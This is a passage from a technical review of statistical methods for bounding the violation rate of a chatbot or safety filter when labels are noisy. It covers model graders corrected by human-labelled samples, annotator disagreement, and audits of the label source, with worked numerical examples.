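true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

In the worked example, the observed rate was 0.6%. If the operator assumes a false alarm rate of 0.5% and no misses, the estimated true rate is about 0.1%. If the false alarm rate is really 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.5%. An operator who isn't sure of the false alarm rate should therefore subtract the lowest plausible value and use the highest plausible miss rate.

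### When the noise is known exactly

Sometimes the operator knows the noise exactly, because someone added it on purpose. Local differential privacy randomises a person's answer before anyone collects it, so no single record reveals much about that person. In randomised response, a common technique, the person gives the true label with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise. Sesia and colleagues give the share of random labels as K/(e^p + K − 1), where K is the number of classes and p is the privacy parameter, with a smaller p meaning stronger privacy.

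With two labels and p = 3, the procedure replaces about 9.5% of labels and leaves about 4.7% of all labels wrong. If an operator collected reports of unsafe answers this way, a true violation rate of 1% would appear as about 5.6%. The formula recovers 1% on average and needs no clean labels. But the false alarms add sampling error, so the operator would need more than six times as many labels to estimate the rate as precisely as with unrandomised reports.

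The randomiser also does not use the chatbot's answer, so its errors are independent of the input by design. Human annotators' errors can depend on the answer, because some answers are harder to judge than others.

### The objection that errors depend on the input

All three noise-model corrections assume that, given the true label, errors don't depend on the input. This assumption fails if annotators tend to miss the same subtle violations that a filter releases. Suppose labellers miss 5% of blatant violations and 55% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common before filtering, so the average miss rate is 30%. If the filter then stops every blatant violation but 1.2% of released outputs are subtle violations, the observed rate is 0.54%, assuming no false alarms. Correcting it with the average miss rate gives 0.77%, so the system appears to meet a 1% limit even though its true rate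 is 1.2%.

Penso and colleagues acknowledge a more general noise model, in which errors can depend on the input, but leave that case open. The best evidence that correction can still work there comes from the photograph datasets CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N. Their human errors were not random replacements, and annotators probably made more of them on unclear images. The corrections of Sesia and colleagues and of Clarkson and colleagues still came close to the 90% target. On CIFAR-10N, the noise-aware method also stayed above the target, but its model of uniform errors didn't fit the data, and its sets were larger than uncorrected ones at all but the highest noise level.

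These results are encouraging for tasks with a 90% target, but they are weak evidence about a 1% limit on violations. With Clarkson and colleagues' correction, coverage on the noisy label sets ranged from 89.8% to 91.7%. Deviations of this size hardly matter when the permitted error is 10%, but a shortfall of 0.2 percentage points would exceed a 1% limit by a fifth. The ten classes were also equally common, so the tests don't show what happens when nearly all the errors that matter fall in one rare class.

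An operator can weaken the assumption by using separate error rates for different groups of outputs, such as bands of the filter's risk score. Errors then need to be independent of the input only within each band. In the example above, a miss rate measured on the released outputs would have been 55%, and correcting with it would have given the true rate of 1.2%. But each band needs its own sample of outputs with reference labels, and miss rates are hardest to measure in the bands that the filter releases because they contain the fewest violations.

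## The view that model graders can label at scale if a human-labelled sample corrects them

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a model grader can label tens of thousands of outputs in a few hours. An operator can have the grader label every output and have people label a small random sample of them. Comparing the two sets of labels on that sample shows how often the grader is wrong, which had to be assumed for the corrections in the previous section.

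Supporters of this view accept that graders make mistakes, including systematic ones. They argue that the mistakes do no harm if the human-labelled sample measures them and the bound allows for the uncertainty in that measurement.

### Two corrections on one example

Suppose an operator tests a chatbot with prompts designed to provoke violations, and wants to show that at most 10% of its answers break the rules. People label 600 randomly chosen answers and find 50 violations, or 8.3%. The exact binomial upper bound on the violation rate is about 10.4%, so the human labels alone are not enough to show that the chatbot meets the 10% limit.

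A model grader then labels the same 600 answers and 20,000 others. Among the 600, it catches 45 of the 50 violations (a miss rate of 10%) and wrongly flags 11 of the 550 safe answers (a false alarm rate of 2%). It flags 1,800 (9.0%) of the 20,000 others.

One way to correct the 9.0% is to put the measured error rates into the rearranged mixing identity from the previous section. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. In the example it gives

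(9.0% − 2%) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.02) = 7.95%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use the two error rates. It asks only how far the grader's average is from the human average on the answers that both have labelled. People found violations in 8.3% of the 600 answers and the grader flagged 56 of them, or 9.3%, so the human-minus-grader difference is −1 percentage point. Adding this to the grader's rate on the other answers gives

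9.0% − 1.0% = 8.0%.

Both corrected estimates are more precise than the estimate from human labels alone. The standard error is 1.13 percentage points for the human labels, 0.77 for Rogan–Gladen and 0.70 for prediction-powered inference. To match the precision of prediction-powered inference without a grader, the operator would need about 1,600 human labels instead of 600. With a normal approximation, the 95% upper bound falls from 10.2% for the human labels to 9.2% for Rogan–Gladen and 9.1% for prediction-powered inference, so the system now passes.

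Labelling an unlimited number of answers with the grader would only reduce the standard error of prediction-powered inference from 0.70 to 0.67 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreements between the grader and the annotators on the 600 human-labelled answers. The grader helps in the example because there are 16 disagreements, far fewer than the 50 violations. When violations are rarer than disagreements, adding the full difference makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

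Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight, where 0 gives the human average and 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which lowers the standard error to 0.64 points. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach from these two sets of labels.

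### What each correction assumes

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled answers to be a random sample from the same population as the answers the grader labels. The estimate is then unbiased for any sample size and any pattern of grader errors. It stays unbiased even if the grader catches every blatant violation and misses every subtle one, because a random sample contains both kinds in the right proportions on average. This avoids the main objection to the noise models in the previous section.

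Rogan–Gladen can work without a random sample, but the grader's miss rate and false alarm rate must be the same in the human-labelled sample as in the rest of the data. Suppose the operator adds known violations to the human-labelled sample until they make up half of the 600 answers. The grader misses 30 of the 300 violations and wrongly flags 6 of the 300 safe answers, so its error rates are still 10% and 2%, and Rogan–Gladen still gives 7.95%. Prediction-powered inference now gives 13%, because it adds the 4-point difference between the human rate of 50% and the grader rate of 46%.

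Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, and say it remains unbiased under a shift between the human-labelled and graded data. That is true if the shift is in how common violations are. But if the added violations are more blatant than those in the rest of the data, the measured miss rate is too low, and so is the estimate. The operator also can't find the extra violations by picking answers that the grader flagged, because those answers contain no misses.

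An operator who can choose the sample can use human labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten violations and ten safe answers, and use its error rates to choose the mix of the two. In the example, the best mix would have about 94 violations among the 600 answers instead of 50, but this would lower the standard error only from 0.77 to 0.75 points.

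Both corrections also assume that the operator chose the grader and its prompt before looking at the human sample. An operator who tries ten prompts on the 600 answers and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements will underestimate the grader's errors.

### Noisy but Valid

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a certification test on the Rogan–Gladen idea. As in learn then test, the null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the limit α, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of certifying a system that should fail.

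The test converts the limit into the rate at which the grader would flag answers from a system exactly at the limit:

α′ = false alarm rate + (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) × α.

In the example, α′ is 2% + 0.88 × 10%, or 10.8%. The grader's rate must be below this by a margin that allows for chance, so the critical value is

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × M(1 − M)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ ].

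M is the grader's miss rate, F is its false alarm rate, and n is the number of answers that only the grader labelled. The human sample contains m₁ violations and m₀ safe answers. The term with n accounts for sampling error in the grader's rate, and the terms with m₁ and m₀ account for uncertainty in M and F.

The margin in the example is 1.2 percentage points, which puts the critical value at 9.6%. The grader flagged 9.0%, so the operator certifies the system. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate contributes more than half of the variance, even though that rate was measured on 550 safe answers and the miss rate on only 50 violations. Most answers are safe, so an error in the false alarm rate moves α′ by almost the same amount.

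If the operator knew both error rates exactly, only the term with n would remain, and the critical value would rise to 10.4%. Feng and colleagues call the difference in performance the "Oracle Gap". In the example, a system with a true violation rate of 8% would pass about half the time with the 600 human labels alone, about four times in five with the grader, and nearly always if the error rates were known.

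### When the grader beats human labels alone

A grader blurs the contrast between good and bad systems. In the example, a system at 8% and a system at the 10% limit differ by 2 points in their true rates but by only 1.76 in the grader's, because errors shrink every difference by a factor of 1 − M − F. The grader is worth using if it reduces the noise by more than it reduces the contrast. For a system with true rate R, a very large number of graded answers and a reasonably large human sample, Feng and colleagues show that the grader gives the more powerful test if and only if

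(1 − M − F)² > [ α² × M(1 − M)/R + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

With R at 8%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.39, so the grader helps. If its false alarm rate were 5% instead of 2%, both sides would be about 0.72, and the operator would gain almost nothing from 20,000 extra labels, even though the grader would still catch 90% of violations and clear 95% of safe answers. The condition becomes harder to meet as violations become rarer.

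### Whether the finite-sample guarantee holds

*Noisy but Valid* proves that the chance of certifying a bad system is at most the chosen level of 5% plus an error term, which arises because the critical value relies on a normal approximation. The term shrinks as the square roots of n, m₁ and m₀ grow, but the theorem gives no constant for it. With 50 violations in the human sample, 1/√m₁ is 0.14, so the theorem doesn't rule out an error rate well above 5%. This is weaker than the abstract's claim of a finite-sample guarantee that the chance stays within the chosen level.

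A simple example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose a grader misses 20% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The operator has 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, as in the paper's simulations, and the human sample contains 10 violations. The grader has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of catching all ten. If it does, the estimated miss rate M is zero, and the allowance for uncertainty about it is also zero because it depends on M(1 − M). The critical value is then about 9.5%. A system exactly at the 10% limit has a grader-reported violation rate of about 8%, so it almost always passes when the grader catches all ten. The chance of certifying it is therefore about 11%, more than twice the permitted 5%.

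Prediction-powered inference with a normal approximation fails in the same way, because the human and grader labels in that sample agree on every answer, so the estimated variance of their differences is zero. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues use is less vulnerable to this because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error count, so a grader with no observed misses isn't treated as perfect. Here the adjustment raises the upper bound from about 8.4% to about 10%.

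Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the approximation may lose precision when human samples are very small or failures are rare, and they suggest using exact binomial bounds instead. In the main example, however, the operator could compute exact or near-exact limits that hold jointly with 95% confidence, then combine the highest plausible miss rate, the lowest plausible false alarm rate and the highest plausible grader rate. The upper bound on the true rate would then be about 11%, which is worse than the 10.4% from the human labels alone.

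### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels and on three real datasets, with 1,000 random draws of the data for each setting. Two of the datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online comments and tweets. A small language model classified each text, and a grader, usually a larger model, labelled the classification right or wrong. A wrong classification counted as a failure. Only the third dataset, SafeRLHF, involves unsafe outputs. It contains answers from the model Alpaca-7B with human safety labels, which the researchers compared with labels from Llama, Qwen and Mistral graders.

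Feng and colleagues report that the rate of false certifications stayed within 5% on all three datasets. Their test did clearly better than human labels alone when the grader was good, but worse when it was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their test. They accept the lower power because their method gives the grader's two error rates, which help an operator choose between graders.

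These results are good evidence that the approximation works at moderate failure rates, but are less informative about systems that rarely fail. The Qwen classifier, for example, got 41% of the tweets wrong.

One of the paper's worked examples uses the same classifier to show how the test can go wrong. The limit was 30% and the human sample had only 25 labels. By chance, the grader's false alarm rate in that sample was 53%, which raised the converted limit to 67%. The grader disagreed with the classifier on 45% of the tweets, so the test certified a classifier that should have failed. A test using only the 25 human labels would not have certified it.

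### Using outside knowledge about the grader

No method in these experiments matched the test with known error rates. Combining prediction-powered inference with a model of the grader, which Feng and colleagues suggest might close the gap, is unlikely to do so for yes-or-no labels. Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best weight already has the smallest possible variance in large samples, and their formulas give the same variance for a maximum-likelihood fit of the violation rate and both error rates together. Closing the gap therefore requires more human labels or information from outside the two datasets.

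Feng and colleagues tried the second option using a constrained form of maximum likelihood. The operator states a range for each error rate, and the method moves any estimate outside its range to the nearest end. They tested loose ranges, which assume only that the grader does better than chance, and tight ranges within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the true values. The ranges reduced the number of good systems that failed, and the reduction was largest when there were fewer than about 50 human labels.

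The tight ranges were centred on the true error rates, which an operator doesn't know. A wrong range can make the test unsafe. Suppose the operator in the main example treats both error rates as known and puts the miss rate at 10%, so the critical value is 10.4%. If the grader actually misses 30% of violations, a system with a true rate of 12% has a grader rate of about 10.2% and passes about nine times in ten. A safe range for the miss rate, one that extends to 30%, makes this mistake much less likely but adds little information beyond the 600 human labels.

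### Choosing a threshold with corrected labels

The methods so far assess one system at a fixed setting, but an operator choosing a filter threshold has to bound the risk at many settings. In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) test the thresholds in a fixed order, as in the first section, but base each test on an upper bound on the corrected risk.

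They offer two bounds that need no normal approximation. For the more general one, they pair each human-labelled output with its own block of grader-labelled outputs. In the main example each of the 600 answers would get a block of 33. They then compute one number for each pair:

grader's average loss in the block + human loss − grader's loss on the human-labelled output.

The prediction-powered estimate is the average of these numbers. They are independent and lie between −1 and 2, so the operator can apply a standard finite-sample bound for averages of bounded quantities.

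The other bound applies to losses that are either 0 or 1. It is the sum of two exact binomial bounds, one on the share of outputs the grader flags and one on the share that are violations it misses. This resembles the most cautious correction in the previous section, except that the human sample now measures the missed share. The bound never subtracts false alarms. In the main example, it is about 9.5% + 1.8% = 11.3%, so using the grader again gives a worse exact bound than the 10.4% from human labels.

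They tested the method on ImageNet photographs with a target of 85% coverage and a permitted failure probability of 10%. An image classifier's best guess served as the model label and was right about 81% of the time. With 130 human labels, the version with a normal approximation missed its coverage target in 18% of the random splits, above the permitted 10%. The general finite-sample bound was valid for every sample size they tried. The binary bound did better than human labels alone when there were few human labels, and the general bound did better as their number grew.

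The binary bound had an advantage in this test that it would not have with a safety grader. The classifier's best guess enters the prediction set no later than the correct label, so using that guess as the label never overstated the loss, and there were no false alarms to subtract.

When they also calibrated on the cheap labels without correction, coverage fell below the target. The same thing happened in the simulation from Einbinder's 2022 paper where wrong labels matched the classifier's best guess.

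### Calibrating a cut-off on the grader's score

An operator can also use the grader's score only to filter answers, and use human scores to set the filter's cut-off. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this for toxic answers in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method generates several candidate answers to each calibration prompt and keeps those with a machine toxicity score below a cut-off. The loss for a prompt is the worst human score among the kept answers. The method then picks the loosest cut-off for which an upper bound on the risk is within the limit, both at that cut-off and at all stricter ones.

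One of their main risk measures is the conditional value at risk, which at the 90% level is the average loss over the worst tenth of prompts. A few very toxic answers raise this measure considerably but hardly change the average over all prompts.

After calibration, the system samples answers to a new prompt until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the machine scores match the human ones poorly, because only the human scores determine the loss. A poor grader makes the cut-off stricter, so the system must generate more answers before one passes.

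The correction requires many human scores. In the experiments, calibration used about 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidate answers each, which could require up to 192,000 human ratings. The researchers instead used Detoxify, an existing toxicity model, in place of human raters. The machine scores came from copies of Detoxify that they had retrained on biased subsets of its data. The rank correlation between the machine scores and the stand-in human scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

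With these scores, the method kept the risk near or below its target on held-out prompts, and it needed fewer samples when the grader was better matched. The experiment checks the mathematics but doesn't show how the method would behave with human scores. A model and its retrained copy may share blind spots that people don't have, and people give different scores to the same answer.

The paper's introduction claims finite-sample control, but the guarantee for its main method holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Two alternative methods in the paper have finite-sample guarantees, but both were more conservative in the tests and required more sampling. The theory for the main method also assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no violation labels.

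### Sending uncertain cases to people

Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference correct the average but not the individual labels. An operator who needs reliable labels for individual answers can use the grader's labels where its confidence is high and have people label the rest. The method of Badshah and colleagues, described earlier, can separate the two groups. On MT-Bench it accepted about half of a Qwen judge's verdicts, so an operator would have to send the other half to annotators.

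Suppose such a method lets the grader label 80% of the 20,000 answers in the main example, with at most 0.5% of those labels wrong, and people label the other 4,000. If the human labels are right, at most 0.4% of all labels are wrong, so the true violation rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the labelled rate. This holds whichever answers the grader gets wrong.

Selective grading needs about 4,600 human labels, far more than the 600 used for correction. People have to label the 4,000 answers the grader is uncertain about and check a random sample of the rest. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the grader's confident labels are wrong, they must check at least 598, even if they find no errors. If 8% of answers are violations, this procedure gives an upper bound of roughly 8.7%, and so does an ordinary binomial bound from 4,600 random human labels without a grader.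 Selective grading therefore makes sense when the operator needs the individual labels, for example to decide which answers to remove, but in this case it has no advantage for estimating a rate.

### What the human sample is taken to measure

All of these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators don't disagree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the human labels carries over to their certificate, and that these labels may be noisy in subjective tasks such as safety.

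The 8.0% in the main example is therefore the violation rate by these annotators' standard. If they raise no false alarms but miss a fifth of the violations an expert panel would find, the rate by the panel's standard is 10%.

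## The view that annotator disagreement should be calibrated to, not removed

The corrections so far require one correct label for every output. When annotators disagree, an operator usually gets that label by majority vote. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) object that a vote discards real uncertainty. If three of five experts call an answer unsafe, it gets the same label as if all five had. The paper proposes calibrating to the whole spread of expert opinion instead.

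Their argument assumes that much expert disagreement is irresolvable, even with more annotations. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly argues that persistent expert disagreement in training data often reflects ambiguity in the concept rather than error. On this view, the reference label for an ambiguous output is a distribution, such as 60% unsafe and 40% safe.

### What a majority vote hides

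Suppose half of all medical cases are clear, and the other half split experts 60 to 40 between two diagnoses. Prediction sets that contain only the majority diagnosis always cover the voted label, so an operator who measures coverage on voted labels would see 100%. But the same sets cover a randomly chosen expert's diagnosis only 80% of the time (100% in clear cases and 60% in ambiguous ones).

Stutz and colleagues show the effect on artificial data. They draw points in a plane from three overlapping clusters, one for each class, so they know each point's true class. A point in the overlap could belong to any of the three classes, but its voted label is always the most probable one. When they calibrate a small neural network on voted labels with a 95% coverage target, its prediction sets cover 95% of the voted labels but far fewer of the true ones.

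They found a similar gap on 1,949 real dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible, and the researchers turned these rankings into probabilities. With a target of 73%, sets calibrated on the top-ranked condition covered only 62% of the experts' probability on average. Calibrating to the full distribution closed the gap, but the average set grew from 2.7 conditions to 4.6.

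The experiment doesn't show that the larger sets contain the patient's actual disease more often, because it checks them only against the dermatologists' opinions. This limitation matters less for safety rules where people disagree about what is acceptable, since there may be no correct answer beyond their opinions.

Whether a calibration looks too cautious can depend on the reference label. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated sets on single annotators' labels but measured coverage against the majority vote, which made the sets look too cautious. If the reference is the label that a random annotator would give, the same sets are exactly as cautious as they should be.

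### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

The method of Stutz and colleagues first turns the annotations for each calibration case into probabilities. If four of five annotators choose one label and the fifth chooses another, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The method then makes m copies of the case and gives each a label drawn at random from this distribution. It scores all the copies and sets the cut-off much as ordinary conformal prediction does.

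With one drawn label per case, this is ordinary conformal prediction on randomly chosen expert labels, with the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α. The result depends on which labels are drawn, though, especially if the calibration set is small. Drawing several labels per case makes the result more stable, but the standard proof no longer applies, because several copies of one case are not exchangeable with a single new case.

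Stutz and colleagues therefore use a different proof. Each round of draws gives a valid p-value for the new label, and the method in effect averages the m p-values. An average of dependent p-values need not be a valid p-value, but twice the average is. This weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage. In their experiments, coverage still stayed close to the target. They also offer a version that sets aside part of the calibration data to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed, which raises the guarantee to nearly 1 − α.

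In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) had too little data to set any aside, so they used the largest of the m p-values instead of the average. This restores the 1 − α guarantee but can only make the sets larger.

Neither remedy seems necessary, because conformal risk control guarantees 1 − α coverage for the original method with any number of draws. Let the loss for a case be the share of its m drawn labels that the prediction set leaves out. Each case then has a single loss between 0 and 1, which never rises as the set grows, and the cases are still exchangeable. With n cases, the conformal risk control rule lets at most αm(n + 1) − m drawn labels fall outside their sets, which gives the same cut-off that Stutz and colleagues use.

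Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a similar problem with confidence scores. In a simulation where annotators split 70 to 30 on some cases, they used voted labels to adjust a classifier's stated confidence. Average calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against voted labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn from the annotator distribution. On their benchmarks, calibrating with one randomly drawn annotation per case worked as well as using the full distribution.

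### Credal sets

Two papers from 2024 predict the distribution of annotators' opinions. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions meant to include the true one. They calibrate these sets to contain the annotators' distribution for a new case with probability at least 1 − α. They tested this on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and coverage met or exceeded the target on average.

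With only a few annotators per case, the guarantee covers the observed vote shares rather than the shares a large panel would give. Extending it to a large panel requires a limit on how far the two can differ, and Javanmardi and colleagues say that choosing this limit is still an open problem in general.

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) convert a credal set of label distributions into a set of labels. They take the smallest label set that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. If the credal set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − α, the label set contains the right label with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α).

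For a yes-or-no safety label, their credal set is a range that starts at 0% or ends at 100%, such as "at most 40% of raters would flag this answer". An operator could use it to hold back answers that many raters might flag, but it does not directly bound the violation rate. Fractional losses are a simpler way to do that.

### Five raters and three violation rates

Conformal risk control works with any bounded loss that never rises as the filter tightens. The loss for a released output can therefore be the share of raters who call it a violation, rather than 0 or 1, with a loss of 0 for a withheld output.

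Suppose a threshold releases all 1,000 outputs in a calibration set, and five raters judge each one. No rater flags 980 of them, one rater flags 10, two raters flag 6, and four raters flag 4. The violation rate depends on how the operator combines the ratings:

- By majority vote it is 0.4%, because only the 4 outputs with four flags count. This is the share of outputs that most of the panel considers violations.
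- For the average rater it is 0.76%, or 38 flags in 5,000 ratings. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rater objects to a randomly chosen output.
- If any flag counts it is 2.0%, the share of outputs that at least one of the five raters objects to.

With 1,000 outputs and a 1% limit, conformal risk control accepts a threshold if the total loss is at most about 9. Here the total is 4 by majority vote, 7.6 for the average rater and 20 if any flag counts, so the threshold passes under the first two measures and fails under the third.

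The any-flag rate suits a policy under which one credible objection is enough, for example when each rater specializes in a different kind of harm. But the rate rises with the number of raters. An output that 20% of people would flag has a 67% chance of at least one flag from five raters and an 89% chance from ten, so a certificate that uses this rule has to include the number of raters.

The average-rater rate is higher than the majority rate here because most of the contested outputs have only one or two flags. It would be lower if ten outputs had three flags each and the rest had none, since the majority rate would then be 1.0% and the average-rater rate 0.6%. With five raters, the majority rate can be up to five thirds of the average-rater rate, because every output that the majority flags has at least three flags. An operator who needs a bound on the majority rate therefore can't simply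 use a bound on the average-rater rate.

### A high-probability bound for the average rater

An operator who wants 95% confidence in this particular threshold can't apply the exact binomial bound to a total loss of 7.6. That bound is for counts of independent yes-or-no events, but an output that two of five raters flag adds 0.4 to the total.

Counting 38 flags in 5,000 ratings does not avoid this problem, because ratings of the same output are not independent. Four outputs account for 16 of the 38 flags, so a slightly different sample of outputs could change the total considerably. Treating the ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points and an upper bound just under 1%. Allowing for the dependence, the standard error is about 0.20 percentage points and the upper bound is about 1.08% with a normal approximation, so the system fails a 1% limit.

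Using only one of the five raters, drawn at random for each output, makes the exact bound valid again. Each output then has a single yes-or-no label, and the chance that it is a flag is the average-rater rate. The draw will contain 7.6 flags on average. If it contains 8, the upper bound is about 1.4%. A general bound for losses between 0 and 1, like those used in learn then test, keeps all five ratings but gives an upper bound of about 1.6% here.

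The operator must make the draw only once, because someone who kept redrawing would soon get a pass. A 1% limit allows at most 4 flags in 1,000 outputs, and about one draw in twenty from these ratings would contain that few.

If only the average rater matters, it is better to collect the 5,000 ratings on 5,000 different outputs, with one randomly chosen rater for each. Then 38 flags would be a binomial count, and the bound just under 1% would be valid. But with one rating per output, the operator couldn't tell which outputs people disagree about, and so couldn't compute the other two rates.

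### Groups that the average hides

A low average can hide a group that the system often harms. In the example, one rater might have flagged all 20 contested outputs, perhaps because they demean a group that only this rater belongs to. That rater's violation rate would then be 2.0%, while the other four would average 0.45%. The overall rate of 0.76% would be a poor estimate for any of the five, and a majority vote would discard 16 of this rater's 20 objections.

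Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, propose training a model to minimise its error on whichever labeller it does worst on. They point out that majority voting can discard rare but critical findings that only some radiologists identify. Their evidence is mathematical, and they ran tests only on synthetic data.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) combines scores from several populations so that coverage holds whichever population a new case comes from. A safety filter can achieve something similar by calibrating a separate threshold on each group's ratings and using the strictest. Tightening the filter never increases any group's loss, so the limit then holds for every group. In the example, the filter would have to hold back at least 11 of the 20 outputs that the strictest rater flagged.

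This protects only groups that the operator has identified in advance, and each group must rate at least 99 outputs for a 1% limit. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) may help find these groups. It uses conformal prediction to look for patterns in how models diverge from individual human annotators in content moderation.

### Who was recruited

The average also depends on who is on the panel. If two of the five raters were like the strictest one, the average-rater rate would be about 1.07%, and conformal risk control would reject the threshold. If none were, the rate would be 0.45%. Caprio and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same annotators label the calibration data and the new case.

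Recruiting enough experts can be difficult. Walls and colleagues invited 14 radio astronomers to classify galaxies, and 8 took part. Even after adding the dataset's original labels as a ninth annotator, they had only 4.7 labels per image on average. They conclude that the difficulty of obtaining such labels severely limits the method in their field.

Stutz and colleagues reply that a majority vote also depends on the choice of experts, and that their method only makes this assumption explicit. This is a fair reply to those who prefer voting, but it doesn't make a poorly chosen panel representative. Setting a separate limit for each group helps more. If every group's rate is at most 1%, the average for any mix of those groups is too, whatever their shares of the panel. The problem remains for people whom no group on the panel represents.

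### Slips that count as opinions

A rater who clicks the wrong button adds to measured disagreement just as a rater with a considered objection does. Venkatesh and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If two annotators each make independent errors on 5% of outputs, they disagree on 9.5% of outputs, even if every output has a definite right answer. In the five-rater example, the 10 single flags could all be slips, and the 4 outputs with four flags could be clear violations that one rater overlooked. Correcting both kinds of error would lower the average-rater rate from 0.76% to 0.64%.

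Majority voting is the better rule if most disagreement comes from slips. Suppose each rater independently overlooks a fifth of all clear violations. The average-rater rate is then a fifth too low, however many raters there are, but a majority vote of five raters misses only about 6% of the violations. Calibrating to disagreement makes sense only for the part that is not error, and the size of that part must be measured for each task.

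An operator can remove some slips by showing raters the contested outputs again, without the other raters' verdicts, and using the second answer. This takes little extra work, since only 20 of the 1,000 outputs in the example are contested. It won't find violations that all five raters overlooked or correct raters' habits. Several of the astronomers told Walls and colleagues that when an image was too blurred to judge, they defaulted to the same one of the three classes. They would probably do so again on a second look, and the method would treat their default as an opinion about the galaxy.

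## The view that the source of the labels must be audited before any bound is reported

Every method so far takes some set of labels as the reference, such as a clean sample, a human check or a panel's range of opinions. Supporters of auditing object that this choice can matter more than any later correction. A bound covers only the observed labels, so an operator should first check whether the labeling procedure measures the right thing.

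Psychologists call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces it to tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality, and applies it to language-model benchmarks. Harm can't be verified directly either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that without a precise account of the concept being measured, it is hard to tell a measurement failure from a conceptual disagreement.

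The most direct test of this view comes from database queries, where experts can check an answer by running it.

### A certificate for database queries

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, study systems that translate plain-language questions into SQL, the standard database query language. The user sees only the table that the query returns, with no sign of an error if the table is wrong, so the system needs a rule for when to decline to answer.

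The tested system writes 50 candidate queries per question, runs them and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group, and its confidence is that group's share of the candidates. Conformal risk control then sets the lowest confidence at which the system may answer. The limit on wrong answers was 10% of all questions, including those the system declines.

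The benchmark has a reference query for each question, and an answer counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. Evaluators usually compare the two on the single database that comes with the benchmark, where queries with different meanings can agree by chance. A query for the youngest pet returns the same result as a query for the youngest dog if the youngest pet is a dog. The stricter label source is a test suite with 24 to 59 extra databases for each original, and the two queries must agree on all of them.

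Liu and colleagues used all 508 questions of the Spider-Realistic benchmark and four models, with three sets of samples per model. They calibrated on half the questions and measured risk on the other half, over 200 random splits. A second set of splits kept the calibration and test databases separate.

### Three label sources, three risks

Liu and colleagues preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before generating the data. They had chosen the benchmark and the measure after an earlier measure narrowly missed its target on another benchmark. Switching from the single database to the test suite raised the measured risk of the same certificates by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of split. For one model, the risk rose from 9.8% to 20.0%. The suite can't accept an answer that the single database rejects, so the switch could not have lowered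 the risk, and only the size of the increase is informative.

To see whether the higher figures were closer to the truth, two SQL experts judged all 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models in one set of samples. They had to run each query, and they saw neither the reference query nor any automatic label. They agreed 97.9% of the time on whether an answer was right or wrong.

| Risk of a certificate set at 10% | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
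|---|---|---|
| Single-database labels | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test-suite labels | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Expert labels | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The expert risks are a post-hoc result, because the preregistration for the expert labels covered a different question. Judged by these risks, the certificates are well outside the harmless case of dispersive noise. The suite understated the expert-judged risk for XiYan and overstated it for Kwai.

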